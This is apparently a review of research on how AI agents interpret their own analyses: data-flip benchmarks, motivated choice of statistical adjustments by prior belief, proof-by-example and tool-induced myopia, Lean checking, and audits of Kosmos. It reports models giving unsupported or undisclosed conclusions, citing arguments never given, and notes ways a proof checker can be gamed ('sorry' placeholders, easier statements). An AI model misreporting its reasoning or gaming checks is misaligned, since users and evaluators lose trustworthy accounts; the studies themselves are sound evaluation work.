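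Opus 5.5 passed 42% of these problems on the original data, Sonnet 5 passed 17%, and Haiku 4.5 passed none. Yet their answers often changed correctly with the data. On the DNA contact problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40, and −1.87 after the swap, when the true value was −2.40. The benchmark gave both answers zero because neither was close enough. Across the four problems, 53% of the Claude models' answers changed as the swap required. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents seem to have been limited by imprecise analysis rather than because they held to prior beliefs.

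### Were the agents wrong to keep their answers?

Eighteen questions is a small sample, and the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed a flip runs from 39% to 80%. Zhang and Li say that computing costs and the need to build and check every edit by hand limited the sample. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions, so that repeated runs of one question don't count as independent evidence. Leaving out two questions that allow a second valid analysis raised the rate of following flips only from 61% to 65%. The broad pattern therefore seems reliable for these questions, but it may not hold for the other 175 in the benchmark, most of which can't be settled with a single statistic.

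Reasoning by elimination is harder to count as a failure. If exactly one of four products sells in summer and the other three plainly sell in winter, the remaining product, ice cream, must be the summer one. Zhang and Li report this pattern separately and find it in roughly one in five correct runs. They don't count these runs as evidence-grounded because the agent would reach the same answer whether or not the file contained the decisive measurement. That is a good reason to say the data didn't establish the answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning bad.

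The answer format also encouraged agents to answer by elimination. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. The credit the benchmark gave after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Much of the agents' failure to act on what they noticed therefore came from questions that gave them no way to do so.

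An agent may also have good reason to think a file is wrong. In one flip, Zhang and Li moved the activity of the gene RHO from rod cells to cone cells. RHO is well known to encode the light-sensitive protein in rods. Sonnet 5 found average values of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, decided that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods.

A rough calculation with invented numbers supports Sonnet. Suppose it gives the textbook a 99.99% chance of being right, and suppose one file in 1,000 has a labelling error that would produce this result. The two explanations for the data then have these weights:

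```
textbook right, file mislabelled:   0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0010
textbook wrong, file correct:       0.0001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0001
```

A mislabelled file is about ten times as likely as a mistake in the textbook, so rods is the better answer if the question is which cells express RHO, but the answer is cones if the question is what this file shows. In some of the benchmark's questions, it is unclear which kind of answer is wanted. For example, the phrase "was used" in the hamstring question about which marker identified the cells could refer to the published study, where the marker was PECAM1.

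Zhang and Li reply that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good practice, but that the agents did so only when the evidence contradicted the expected answer. In most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, where there was much less reason to suspect an error. Zhang and Li add that their measure penalises answers that stop responding to the data, not prior knowledge itself.

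The reply about ordinary-looking flips is the most convincing, since no textbook contradicts them. The experiment with hidden names can't settle this point, because an agent that sensibly distrusts impossible biology would also follow more flips once it could no longer recognise the biology. The agents also expressed doubts that a user who saw only the chosen option would miss. Each run included a separate judgment of whether the data supported the answer. The agent claimed full support in only 13% of runs that kept the old answer after a flip, compared with 84% of runs that followed the flip.

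### Scores that reward following the data

The benchmark's score did not reflect these judgments. Nearly nine times in ten, a run that followed a flip scored lower than one that ignored it. This is unavoidable when answers are compared with a fixed key, because the key does not account for the changed data. More surprisingly, a judge model that could read the analysis did no better, picking the run that followed the flip only 12% of the time, counting ties as half.

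Zhang and Li then told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if they matched the reference answer. The figure rose to 83% with Opus 5.5 as the judge and to 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new instructions worked less well after withdrawals, where the judges still gave some credit to unsupported answers. The option to say that the data are insufficient helps with withdrawals but not with flips. Agents rarely chose it after flips, and they were right not to, because flipped data do support an answer.

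For synthetic problems, Zhang and Li suggest also crediting answers that change correctly with the data, even if they miss the exact value. They recommend that benchmarks supply a checked withdrawal and flip for every question and report how well agents do without data. This would take a lot of work and would exclude questions without a clear deciding statistic.

### Choosing the analysis that fits the belief

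A strong prior can justify a different conclusion from the same numbers, so a difference alone doesn't prove that an agent has reasoned badly. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) looked for a way to distinguish reasonable use of a prior from bias. A reasonable analyst chooses a method for reasons that don't depend on the result, while a biased one changes method when the result is unwelcome.

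Yang gave four agents 20,000 invented health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The records were identical each time except for the exposure's name, which was COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol use. When asked beforehand, all four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

In these records the exposure is harmful. An analysis that adjusts for patients' earlier characteristics gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, where 1 would mean no effect. Also adjusting for follow-up visits and medication after the exposure is a flaw, because the exposure may have caused them, and it makes the effect shrink or disappear. GLM-5.2 called the exposure harmful in 100% of alcohol runs but only 12% of vaccination runs. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the flawed analysis as its preferred one in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs.

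This would be defensible if vaccination and alcohol called for different adjustments. To test that, Yang made a second set of records in which the exposure has no effect and the flawed adjustment makes it look harmful. If the agents had chosen adjustments to suit the exposure, they would have kept using the flawed one mainly for vaccination. Instead, GLM-5.2 preferred it in 20% of alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, and neither preferred it in any vaccination run. Opus 4.8 stopped preferring it altogether, and GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred it in either set.

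Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which is about right, since the reversal is clear in only some agents and comes from one medical task. The agents' persistence also suggests this. In the harmful records, after running the sound analysis, Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 further commands when the exposure was vaccination and 1.1 when it was alcohol. Agents often replaced a correct estimate with a worse one, which is different from gathering evidence and leaving it unused. The replacement is a method error, and discarding the sound result for no good reason is close to a misreading.

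*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a similar effect with assigned beliefs. Agents told to hold opposing views often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. Yang's agents relied on beliefs of their own, which a user would have had no reason to expect.

Clearer instructions reduced the influence of prior beliefs. When Yang specified that the aim was to estimate the total causal effect of the exposure, GLM-5.2 found harm in 28% of vaccination runs, up from 12%. When Yang also labelled the follow-up visits and medication as post-exposure measures, the figure rose to 46%. For alcohol, the figure was 100% with every version of the instructions.

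## How does correct computation lead to unsupported mathematical conclusions?

Suppose an agent has to decide whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It runs this code:

```
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

Suppose an agent uses Python to test whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39. Python prints `True`, which is correct because all 40 values, from 41 to 1,601, are prime. The agent then concludes that the formula always gives a prime, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41².

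The agent misread the output, because the code checked only 40 cases and the conclusion covers infinitely many. Checking one more case would have exposed this mistake, but no number of cases can prove a claim about all whole numbers without further argument. Here algebra settles the question, because the formula equals n(n + 1) + 41, and at n = 40 both terms are multiples of 41, so their sum is too.

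### When a finite check is a proof

A finite check can prove a general claim if an argument reduces every case to the ones checked. For example, n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. The remainder of n⁵ − n on division by 30 depends only on the remainder of n, which has 30 possible values. If code tests n from 0 to 29 and prints `True`, the claim therefore holds for every n. The output is the same as in the prime example, where the agent had no such argument.

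*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of language models on olympiad problems, calls the mistake "proof by example". In its illustration, a solver has to show that 3²ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 8. The solver computes 8, 80 and 728 for the first three values of n and declares the claim proved. The claim is true, but the solution lacks a step such as this one:

`9^(n+1) − 1 = 9 × (9^n − 1) + 8`

This line shows that if one value is divisible by 8, the next one is too, so checking n = 1 would be enough.

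Graders of written proofs have rules against inferring a general result from examples alone. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its human judges to fail any solution that generalises from a pattern without proving the relevant properties. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) had a judge model look for solutions that justify a general inequality by testing a few special values. Solvers may use such values only as illustrations.

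Finite checks are still useful for deciding what to try to prove. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system for the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find how long a simple program of a given size can run before it stops. The system tries to prove a conjecture about a program's behaviour only if the conjecture correctly predicts every recorded step.

### Tool-induced myopia

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, November 2025) describes a wider version of this problem, which it calls "tool-induced myopia". A model with access to Python narrows its reasoning to what Python can compute. It may list cases instead of proving a result, skip derivations, or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible answer. The definition assumes that the model calls the tool correctly and the code runs without error. Using Python for an exact calculation doesn't count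 as myopia if the model also supplies the necessary reasoning.

One example problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all 15 ways of forming the pairs for each starting number up to some limit. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer, which was correct.

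A short argument would have turned the search into a proof. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the product on the other side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The two sides can be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6 and checking six starting numbers is enough. Gemini had already derived the expression n² − 3n − 18 for one of the pairings, but used it only to find the solution n = 6.

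In another example, the task is to find the most cells a chess piece can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one, when each move must go to a neighbouring cell in a different column. The model o4-mini correctly answered 43, but cited a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave. The maximum can't exceed 43 because every move switches between odd and even columns. The even columns have only 21 cells, so the piece can visit at most 22 cells in the odd ones, for a total of 43.

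Tool-induced myopia can involve misreading, as when Gemini treated a limited search as if it had covered every integer. It can also involve reporting what the code found without giving the derivation, which is not a misreading if the answer contains no claim beyond the output.

### 1,679 problems and four measures

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark called PYMATH. They started with 3,472 competition problems from four existing collections and asked GPT-5 whether Python would help to solve each one and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers also labelled a random sample of 40 problems. Of the problems in that sample that GPT-5 would have kept, both researchers agreed that 76.2% belonged, so PYMATH probably includes a fair number of problems that don't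 fit the description.

Seven models were each tested on 1,000 problems, with and without Python, and the remaining problems were kept for training. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | What it records | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Problems with a correct final answer | 37.8% | 43.3% |
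| Missing steps | Steps of the reference solution that the model's solution lacks | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Win rate | Comparisons in which GPT-5 found fewer errors in this version's solution | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step score | Correctness according to a small model trained to score individual steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

On average, Python raised accuracy but made the other three measures worse. The share of missing steps rose for all seven models, but each of the other measures had exceptions. Claude Opus 4 won 58.6% of the comparisons judged by GPT-5 when it used Python, and o4-mini won 50.9%. These two models also gained the most accuracy from the tool, 12.5 and 19.3 points. Claude Opus 4's step score still fell from 77.9% to 57.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher step score with Python, and GPT-4.1-mini was slightly less accurate with it.

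The gap in reasoning generally widened as models made more tool calls. Harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to argue well, so this trend doesn't show that the calls themselves widened the gap. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that longer or more complex code was not significantly related to missing steps.

With Python, models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic. But in nearly all cases they made more logical errors, unsupported assumptions and poor choices of strategy, and fewer of their solutions were free of errors.

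### How strong is the evidence?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues calculated the three reasoning measures only for problems that the models answered correctly, so the results show correct but poorly supported conclusions. The version with Python was better on average for someone who needs only the number. The poor support is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the argument, for instance to extend it to a larger board.

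The missing-steps measure also penalizes some valid solutions. For the six-integers problem, a script combined with the proof that n is at most 6 would be a complete solution, yet it could lack most steps of a reference solution that works through the cases by hand. A model that solves more problems with Python may also be solving harder ones, whose solutions have more steps to miss. This could explain part of a 2.6-point rise.

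GPT-5 was one of the seven models tested, but it also chose the problems, compared the solutions and identified the missing steps, so the researchers checked some solutions by hand. They considered only solutions that had a correct answer, lost the comparison with the version without Python, and contained a step marked as wrong. From these, they took the ten with the most missing steps for each model. Two of the researchers found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of the 70 solutions. The selection favored flawed solutions, so the rate among all tool-using solutions could be much lower.

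Weaker models often used phrases such as "one numerically finds" or "systematic checks show", which revealed that they were relying on code results instead of a derivation. GPT-5 tended to use the code's result in place of a derivation without disclosing the substitution.

### Prompting and retraining GPT-4.1

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was to tell the model, in a sentence after each problem, to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The second was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour one in each pair. GPT-4.1 produced the preferred solutions when given the extra sentence. To create the rejected ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages of the same solutions so that they relied on the code's output and skipped reasoning. Both solutions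 in a pair reached the same correct answer, so the model could not learn to prefer one for its final answer.

| GPT-4.1 with Python | Final accuracy | Missing steps | Wins against the unmodified version with Python | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With the extra sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| After training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

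A win rate of 50% would mean no difference, so the extra sentence had a small effect and the training a larger one. (The paper presents 52.7% as a rise from 45.6%, but the 45.6% came from comparisons with GPT-4.1 without Python.) The sentence also removed 1.9 of the 2.4 points of accuracy that Python had added. Training brought missing steps below the 48.1% that GPT-4.1 had without tools, but it raised accuracy by only about six problems in 1,000. Step scores fell with both remedies, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take as a sign that training did not fully restore the correctness of individual steps.

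### Taking the tools away

If tools crowd out reasoning, removing them should sometimes improve the answers. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested this with the open models Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6 on science questions and on AIME 26, a set of 30 competition problems. They removed the tool descriptions and related instructions but kept the rest of the harness. Average accuracy rose in three of four comparisons under the OpenCode harness and fell in three of four under ZeroClaw.

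Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode attempted each of 30 AIME problems four times with tools and four times without. It was right in 104 of the 120 attempts with tools and in 116 of the 120 without them. It was less consistent with tools but solved every problem at least once, whereas without them it solved 29 problems on all four attempts and never solved the other one. Since the instructions changed along with the tools, the experiment can't show that running code lowered the agent's accuracy.

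*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research-level problems written by mathematicians, came closer to isolating the effect of code. On questions with a definite final answer, GPT-5 scored 60.3% with web search and 50.4% when it could also run code. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 treats mathematical questions as programming tasks when it can. But a full set of tools, including Python and web search, raised the scores of newer models, from 63.1% to 73.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 63.1% to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

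In other cases, a model needs to run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, found that letting models revise their prediction up to three times helped little when they kept their earlier program and its output but could no longer run code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a third pattern, in which Qwen3-235B works out an answer itself and then uses Python to check it. Counting tool calls doesn't distinguish this from a model that relies on the code for its reasoning.

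Zhou and colleagues also measured how certain models were of their next words after seeing a tool's output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

`H = −Σ p_i ln p_i`

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Zhou and colleagues calculated entropy over only the most likely tokens.

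Entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong, though the details depended on the harness. On a benchmark of questions with images, Gemma-4-31B produced long wrong answers with low entropy in OpenCode, but in ZeroClaw its wrong answers had higher entropy on average than its right ones. A model's growing certainty after a tool output is therefore poor evidence that it has understood the output. An agent that has just seen `True` for 40 primes could write "so the formula always gives a prime" with very low entropy.

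### Newer models

Expert grading shows more clearly whether newer models can support their conclusions. In the July 2026 version of Schmitt and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the problems that required a proof and scored 75% on final answers. The two sets of questions differ somewhat, so the gap only roughly indicates how often a correct answer lacked a full proof. Mistakes were often limited to one false claim or convenient assumption that the model confidently called a "well-known result", and models almost never admitted that they were stuck.

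Models may be more willing to withhold a proof when a bad one lowers their score. In the third round of First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, two or three expert referees scored each submission from −1 to 1. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right in October 2026 and a system called ProofCouncil got nine. A system based on Claude Opus 5.5 got three right and declined to submit five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a "correct" proof could still contain small, easily fixed errors.

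A single computed case can refute a general claim, as 1,681 does for the prime formula, but cannot prove one. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT models, up to GPT-6 Astra Pro, 200 randomly chosen conjectures from new mathematics papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved, as the instructions allowed. A new instance of the same model reviewed the proposals and passed 84% of them.

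A valid counterexample refutes a conjecture as written, but it may not refute the idea behind it. Some of the proposed counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, that the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. The models sometimes acknowledged this by writing that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated".

These evaluations show that current models can prove hard results, but they don't count how many failures came from mistaking a finite check for a proof, or show how often models still make this mistake when they run code.

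### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker makes the mistake much harder to miss. Lean, the most widely used one in this research, is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes both a statement and its proof. As Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, explains, Lean accepts a proof only if every step is legal and no unproven assumption is used. The checked version of the prime example looks like this:

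```
theorem first_forty (n : ℕ) (h : n < 40) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

The last line splits the problem into 40 cases and verifies each one. If the agent deletes the condition `n < 40` to claim the result for every n, Lean rejects the proof, so the invalid inference now produces an error message, as a crash does in Python.

Agents can use these messages to repair their proofs. In *Case study* (2026), a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first incorrect step reported by another checker, LPTP, and the model analysed the error and tried again. In *VERITAS* (2026), after five attempts at each theorem, a search guided by Lean's feedback raised Claude Haiku 5.5's share of proved theorems by 15.2 percentage points, to 86.9%, and GPT-6 Luna's by 21.7 points, to 82.8%.

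The protection depends on how the evaluator runs the checker. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an unfinished proof compile, and a model could also prove an easier statement than the one it was given. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) blocks both by rejecting any response with such placeholders and attaching the model's proof to the original statement. With these safeguards, a model gets no credit for a numerical pattern alone. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, require a Lean proof or disproof for each of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

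Users can still draw the wrong conclusion from a successful check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof. The successful check shows that the statement is true, but a user could misread it as showing that the original argument was valid.

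The same gap can occur in research. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code, which uses a different calculation. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem is proved. But the Lean check covers only the argument in the Lean files, so anyone relying on the paper's stronger estimate has to verify it separately.

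## How well do agents interpret their own data analyses and experiments?

No program can check whether a dataset supports a scientific conclusion the way Lean can check whether a proof establishes a theorem. To measure how often agents draw sound conclusions from their own analyses, researchers have to ask experts to redo the work or have another model read the trajectories. Their results suggest that agents are better at calculating than at interpreting, but the evidence is weaker than the published percentages make it look.

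### 102 statements by Kosmos

Kosmos, an agent system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research question, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four scientific reports. In an average run, it performs 166 data analyses and 36 literature reviews, writing 42,000 lines of code and covering 1,500 papers. It stores summaries of the results and uses them to choose its next tasks.

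Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from a data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combines the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement "Supported" or "Refuted" without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited. To mark a statement "Supported", they had to reproduce it independently if it was about data, or find a primary source that backed it if it was about the literature. An interpretation has no calculation to rerun and often no single source to look up, so its grade depends more on the expert's judgment.

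| Origin of the statement | Upheld | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

The counts are inferred from the percentages, as they are the only whole numbers that fit all four and add up to 102. The intervals are calculated from the counts, and the one for interpretations is very wide. If interpretations and data statements were equally reliable, a gap as unlikely as this one would turn up about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, but they come from only three reports. One bad analysis could have made several of them wrong, so the real uncertainty is larger.

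Even if the gap is real, misreading may explain only a small part of it. Suppose each interpretation rests on one result from the data and one from the literature, with independent errors. Both results would be right in about 70% of cases (0.855 × 0.821). Kosmos would then get about 13 of 19 interpretations right if it made no new mistakes in combining the results, and it got 11. The assumption is crude, but it shows how cascade errors could produce most of the drop.

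In one run, Kosmos clearly overreached after calculating correctly. The data came from mouse brains, some of which researchers had cooled by activating certain neurons, a treatment that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos calculated how the levels of various substances changed, and for the 15 that changed most, its estimates were almost identical to those of the scientists who collected the data (R² = 0.998). Like them, it concluded that cooled brains recycle more of their nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

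Cells can also make nucleotides from scratch. Kosmos then ruled this out because the levels of the raw materials showed no strong relationship with the levels of the products. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast cells were making it or using it up. The level of a substance can stay the same whether cells make and use it quickly or slowly. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is therefore not definitive.

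### Testing Kosmos against random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation. They rebuilt each result from public data, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes to check whether the genes that Kosmos chose did better than random ones.

| Claim by Kosmos | Result in the data | Random genes that did at least as well |
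|---|---|---|
| DNA damage response genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to such damage | Rank correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses a group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
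| A 12-gene score predicts the recurrence of prostate cancer | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% |
| The same 12-gene score | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the p53 claim false, the CDO1 claim well supported and the 12-gene score uncertain. OGT didn't pass their test either.

These data could not have established the p53 claim. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of those give a rank correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance in two of the 24 orders, or 8.3% of the time, so no result from four cell lines could have met the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary two-sided test. An agent could work this out from the number of data points before looking at the correlation.

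The 12-gene score is a subtler case. Its hazard ratio means that a one-unit rise in the score goes with about 2.5 times the rate of recurrence, with a p-value of 0.007. An agent could correctly read this p-value as evidence that the score is related to recurrence, but would be wrong to conclude that these 12 genes are unusually informative, because the p-value only compares the score with one that has no relationship to recurrence. In tumours, the activity of many genes tracks how fast cells are dividing, so a random set of genes can predict recurrence too. More than a third of the random sets had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1 as the score's. The score did better on concordance, the share of pairs of patients that it puts in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5.

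The success with CDO1 also deserves some caution, because 39 of the 10,000 random genes (0.39%) correlated with the response at least as strongly. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching many genes for a strong correlation, then finding one in the same dataset is weak confirmation. Nusrat and Nusrat note that their tests reused the data Kosmos had analysed and that new data would be better.

Their audit shows which claims the data support, but not where Kosmos went wrong on the others. Kosmos may have misread a weak correlation, or its code may have computed something else. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos used known biology to build a convincing story about p53. If so, this is another case of prior knowledge outweighing data.

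### Turning 25,000 runs into graphs

Seeing how agents use their evidence requires reading the steps between the data and the conclusion. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains by three models, GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and the open model gpt-oss-120b (2025).

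Four of the domains consist mainly of workflow tasks with a well-defined route to the answer, such as setting up a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent must form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, work out which ions a solution contains, or infer the layout of an electrical circuit. Planning a molecule's synthesis falls between these two groups because it requires a strategic search through many possible routes.

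Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the trajectories into graphs in two stages. It first labelled each step by its function, such as stating a hypothesis (H), testing a prediction (T), gathering evidence (E), updating a belief (U) or committing to a hypothesis (C). It then drew an arrow wherever one step depended on another or referred to it. A short invented run on the ion task could look like this:

```
H   the solution contains silver
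T   add hydrochloric acid
E   no precipitate forms
C   report silver

arrows:   H → T → E        H → C
```

Silver and chloride form a white solid, so a clear solution is evidence against silver. The agent ran the right test and got a correct result, but no arrow leads from that result to any later step. Ríos-García and colleagues call this pattern "evidence non-uptake", in which an agent gets a result and proceeds without using it. They searched all the graphs for this pattern and several others.

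| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| A result goes unused | 68% |
| A hypothesis draws on evidence | 65% |
| A hypothesis has no experiment to test it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents often formed hypotheses from evidence but much less often tested and revised them. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of runs on workflow tasks, 66% on synthesis planning and 60% on the hypothesis-driven tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the problem requires.

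### Is unused evidence always an error?

The rate is highest where it should matter least. An agent setting up a simulation may write a file, receive a message that the file exists, and move on without referring to the message again, which is not a mistake. On the more guided workflow tasks, the best combinations of model and harness came close to a perfect score in molecular simulation and surface construction. Ríos-García and colleagues describe the agents' reasoning as adequate for executing workflows.

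The unit of counting inflates the figure too, since one unused result is enough to put a whole run among the 68%. Suppose an agent makes 20 observations in a run and has a 5% chance of leaving each one unused. The share of runs with at least one unused result would be

`1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64`

so 64% of runs would show the pattern even though the agent used 95% of its evidence. Longer runs would show it more often, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

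An agent can also use a result without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could draw an arrow only if the trajectory contained some sign of a connection, and models differ in how much of their reasoning they write down. Deleting or reversing the evidence, as Zhang and Li did with their biology datasets, shows whether a result affected the answer even if the agent never mentioned it.

"The agent never updates a belief" also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that starts with the right hypothesis and confirms it has nothing to revise. A more informative test would be how often an agent changes its hypothesis after a result contradicts it. The agent in the silver example fails this test, but the test doesn't apply to the simulation example.

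The 60% for hypothesis-driven tasks is more worrying, because those tasks reward agents that eliminate wrong answers and the agents did poorly on them. On the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60%. The chance that four to six independent attempts would all succeed was under 5%. Many of the unused results in these runs were probably misreadings in the broad sense that the agent's next action ignored what it had just seen, but the published rates don't separate those from harmless omissions.

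Showing agents good reasoning helped only a little. Ríos-García and colleagues inserted steps from earlier successful runs into an agent's history before it started. On workflow tasks such as predicting the properties of materials with machine learning, one or two steps were enough to raise success above the baseline. On synthesis planning and the ion and spectra tasks, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of the solution.

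### The model or the harness?

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much the model and the harness each contributed to differences in success. They estimated each model's abilities from its answers to separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They then built a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task, the harness and the amount of detail the tools returned. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance the statistical model explained, the combination of domain and task scope for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. They conclude that changing the harness can't fix how agents treat evidence.

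The 1.5% is weaker support for this than it looks, because the study compared very different models in very similar harnesses and so was bound to attribute more of the variance to the models. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer and more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both harnesses, ReAct and a standard tool-calling loop, simply run the tool and add its output to the conversation. The choice of harness can matter more when harnesses treat outputs differently. In Zhang, Chundur and colleagues' chemistry experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by about nine points depending on whether the harness pasted in the simulation report or saved it to a file.

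### Right numbers without a conclusion

Agents show the same gap between computing a figure and knowing what it means when they analyze business data. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 open-ended questions about such data. In one, a sales leader for Coca-Cola asks which types of outlet to sign more contracts with and which to cut. Agents did best on questions about what had happened, and their scores dropped sharply on questions about why it had happened or what to do next.

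Yet Lei and colleagues attribute an average of only 20.3% of failures to interpretation and synthesis, compared with 20.65% to planning and 59.05% to execution and calculation, which also includes method errors. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

These figures seem to conflict with the Kosmos results, where interpretations were the statements most often wrong, but the two papers measure different things. Mitchener and colleagues report how often each kind of statement was wrong, while Lei and colleagues report how failures divide between stages. The Kosmos results imply 21 refuted statements: eight data analyses, five statements from the literature and eight interpretations. Interpretation accounts for 38% of these, the same share as data analysis, because the reports contained nearly three times as many statements about data as interpretations.

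Lei and colleagues also describe "calculator behavior" in OpenAI's o3, which could compute the right numbers but often failed to turn them into insights. In the researchers' own harness, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same on accuracy (29.5 and 30.3 out of 100), but o3 scored 24.0 on insightfulness and Gemini scored 41.5. An agent can fail to produce insights without misreading its results. If the online shop's agent had only printed the table of purchase rates, its report would have been useless for deciding about the new page, but it would have contained no unsupported claim.

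### Losing track of earlier results

In a long analysis, an agent has to interpret results it produced many steps ago, some of which no longer apply. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 analyses built from notebooks on Kaggle, a data science competition site. Each analysis is a single session with an average of 33 requests. The requests build on each other, change earlier definitions, introduce temporary assumptions or return to previous versions.

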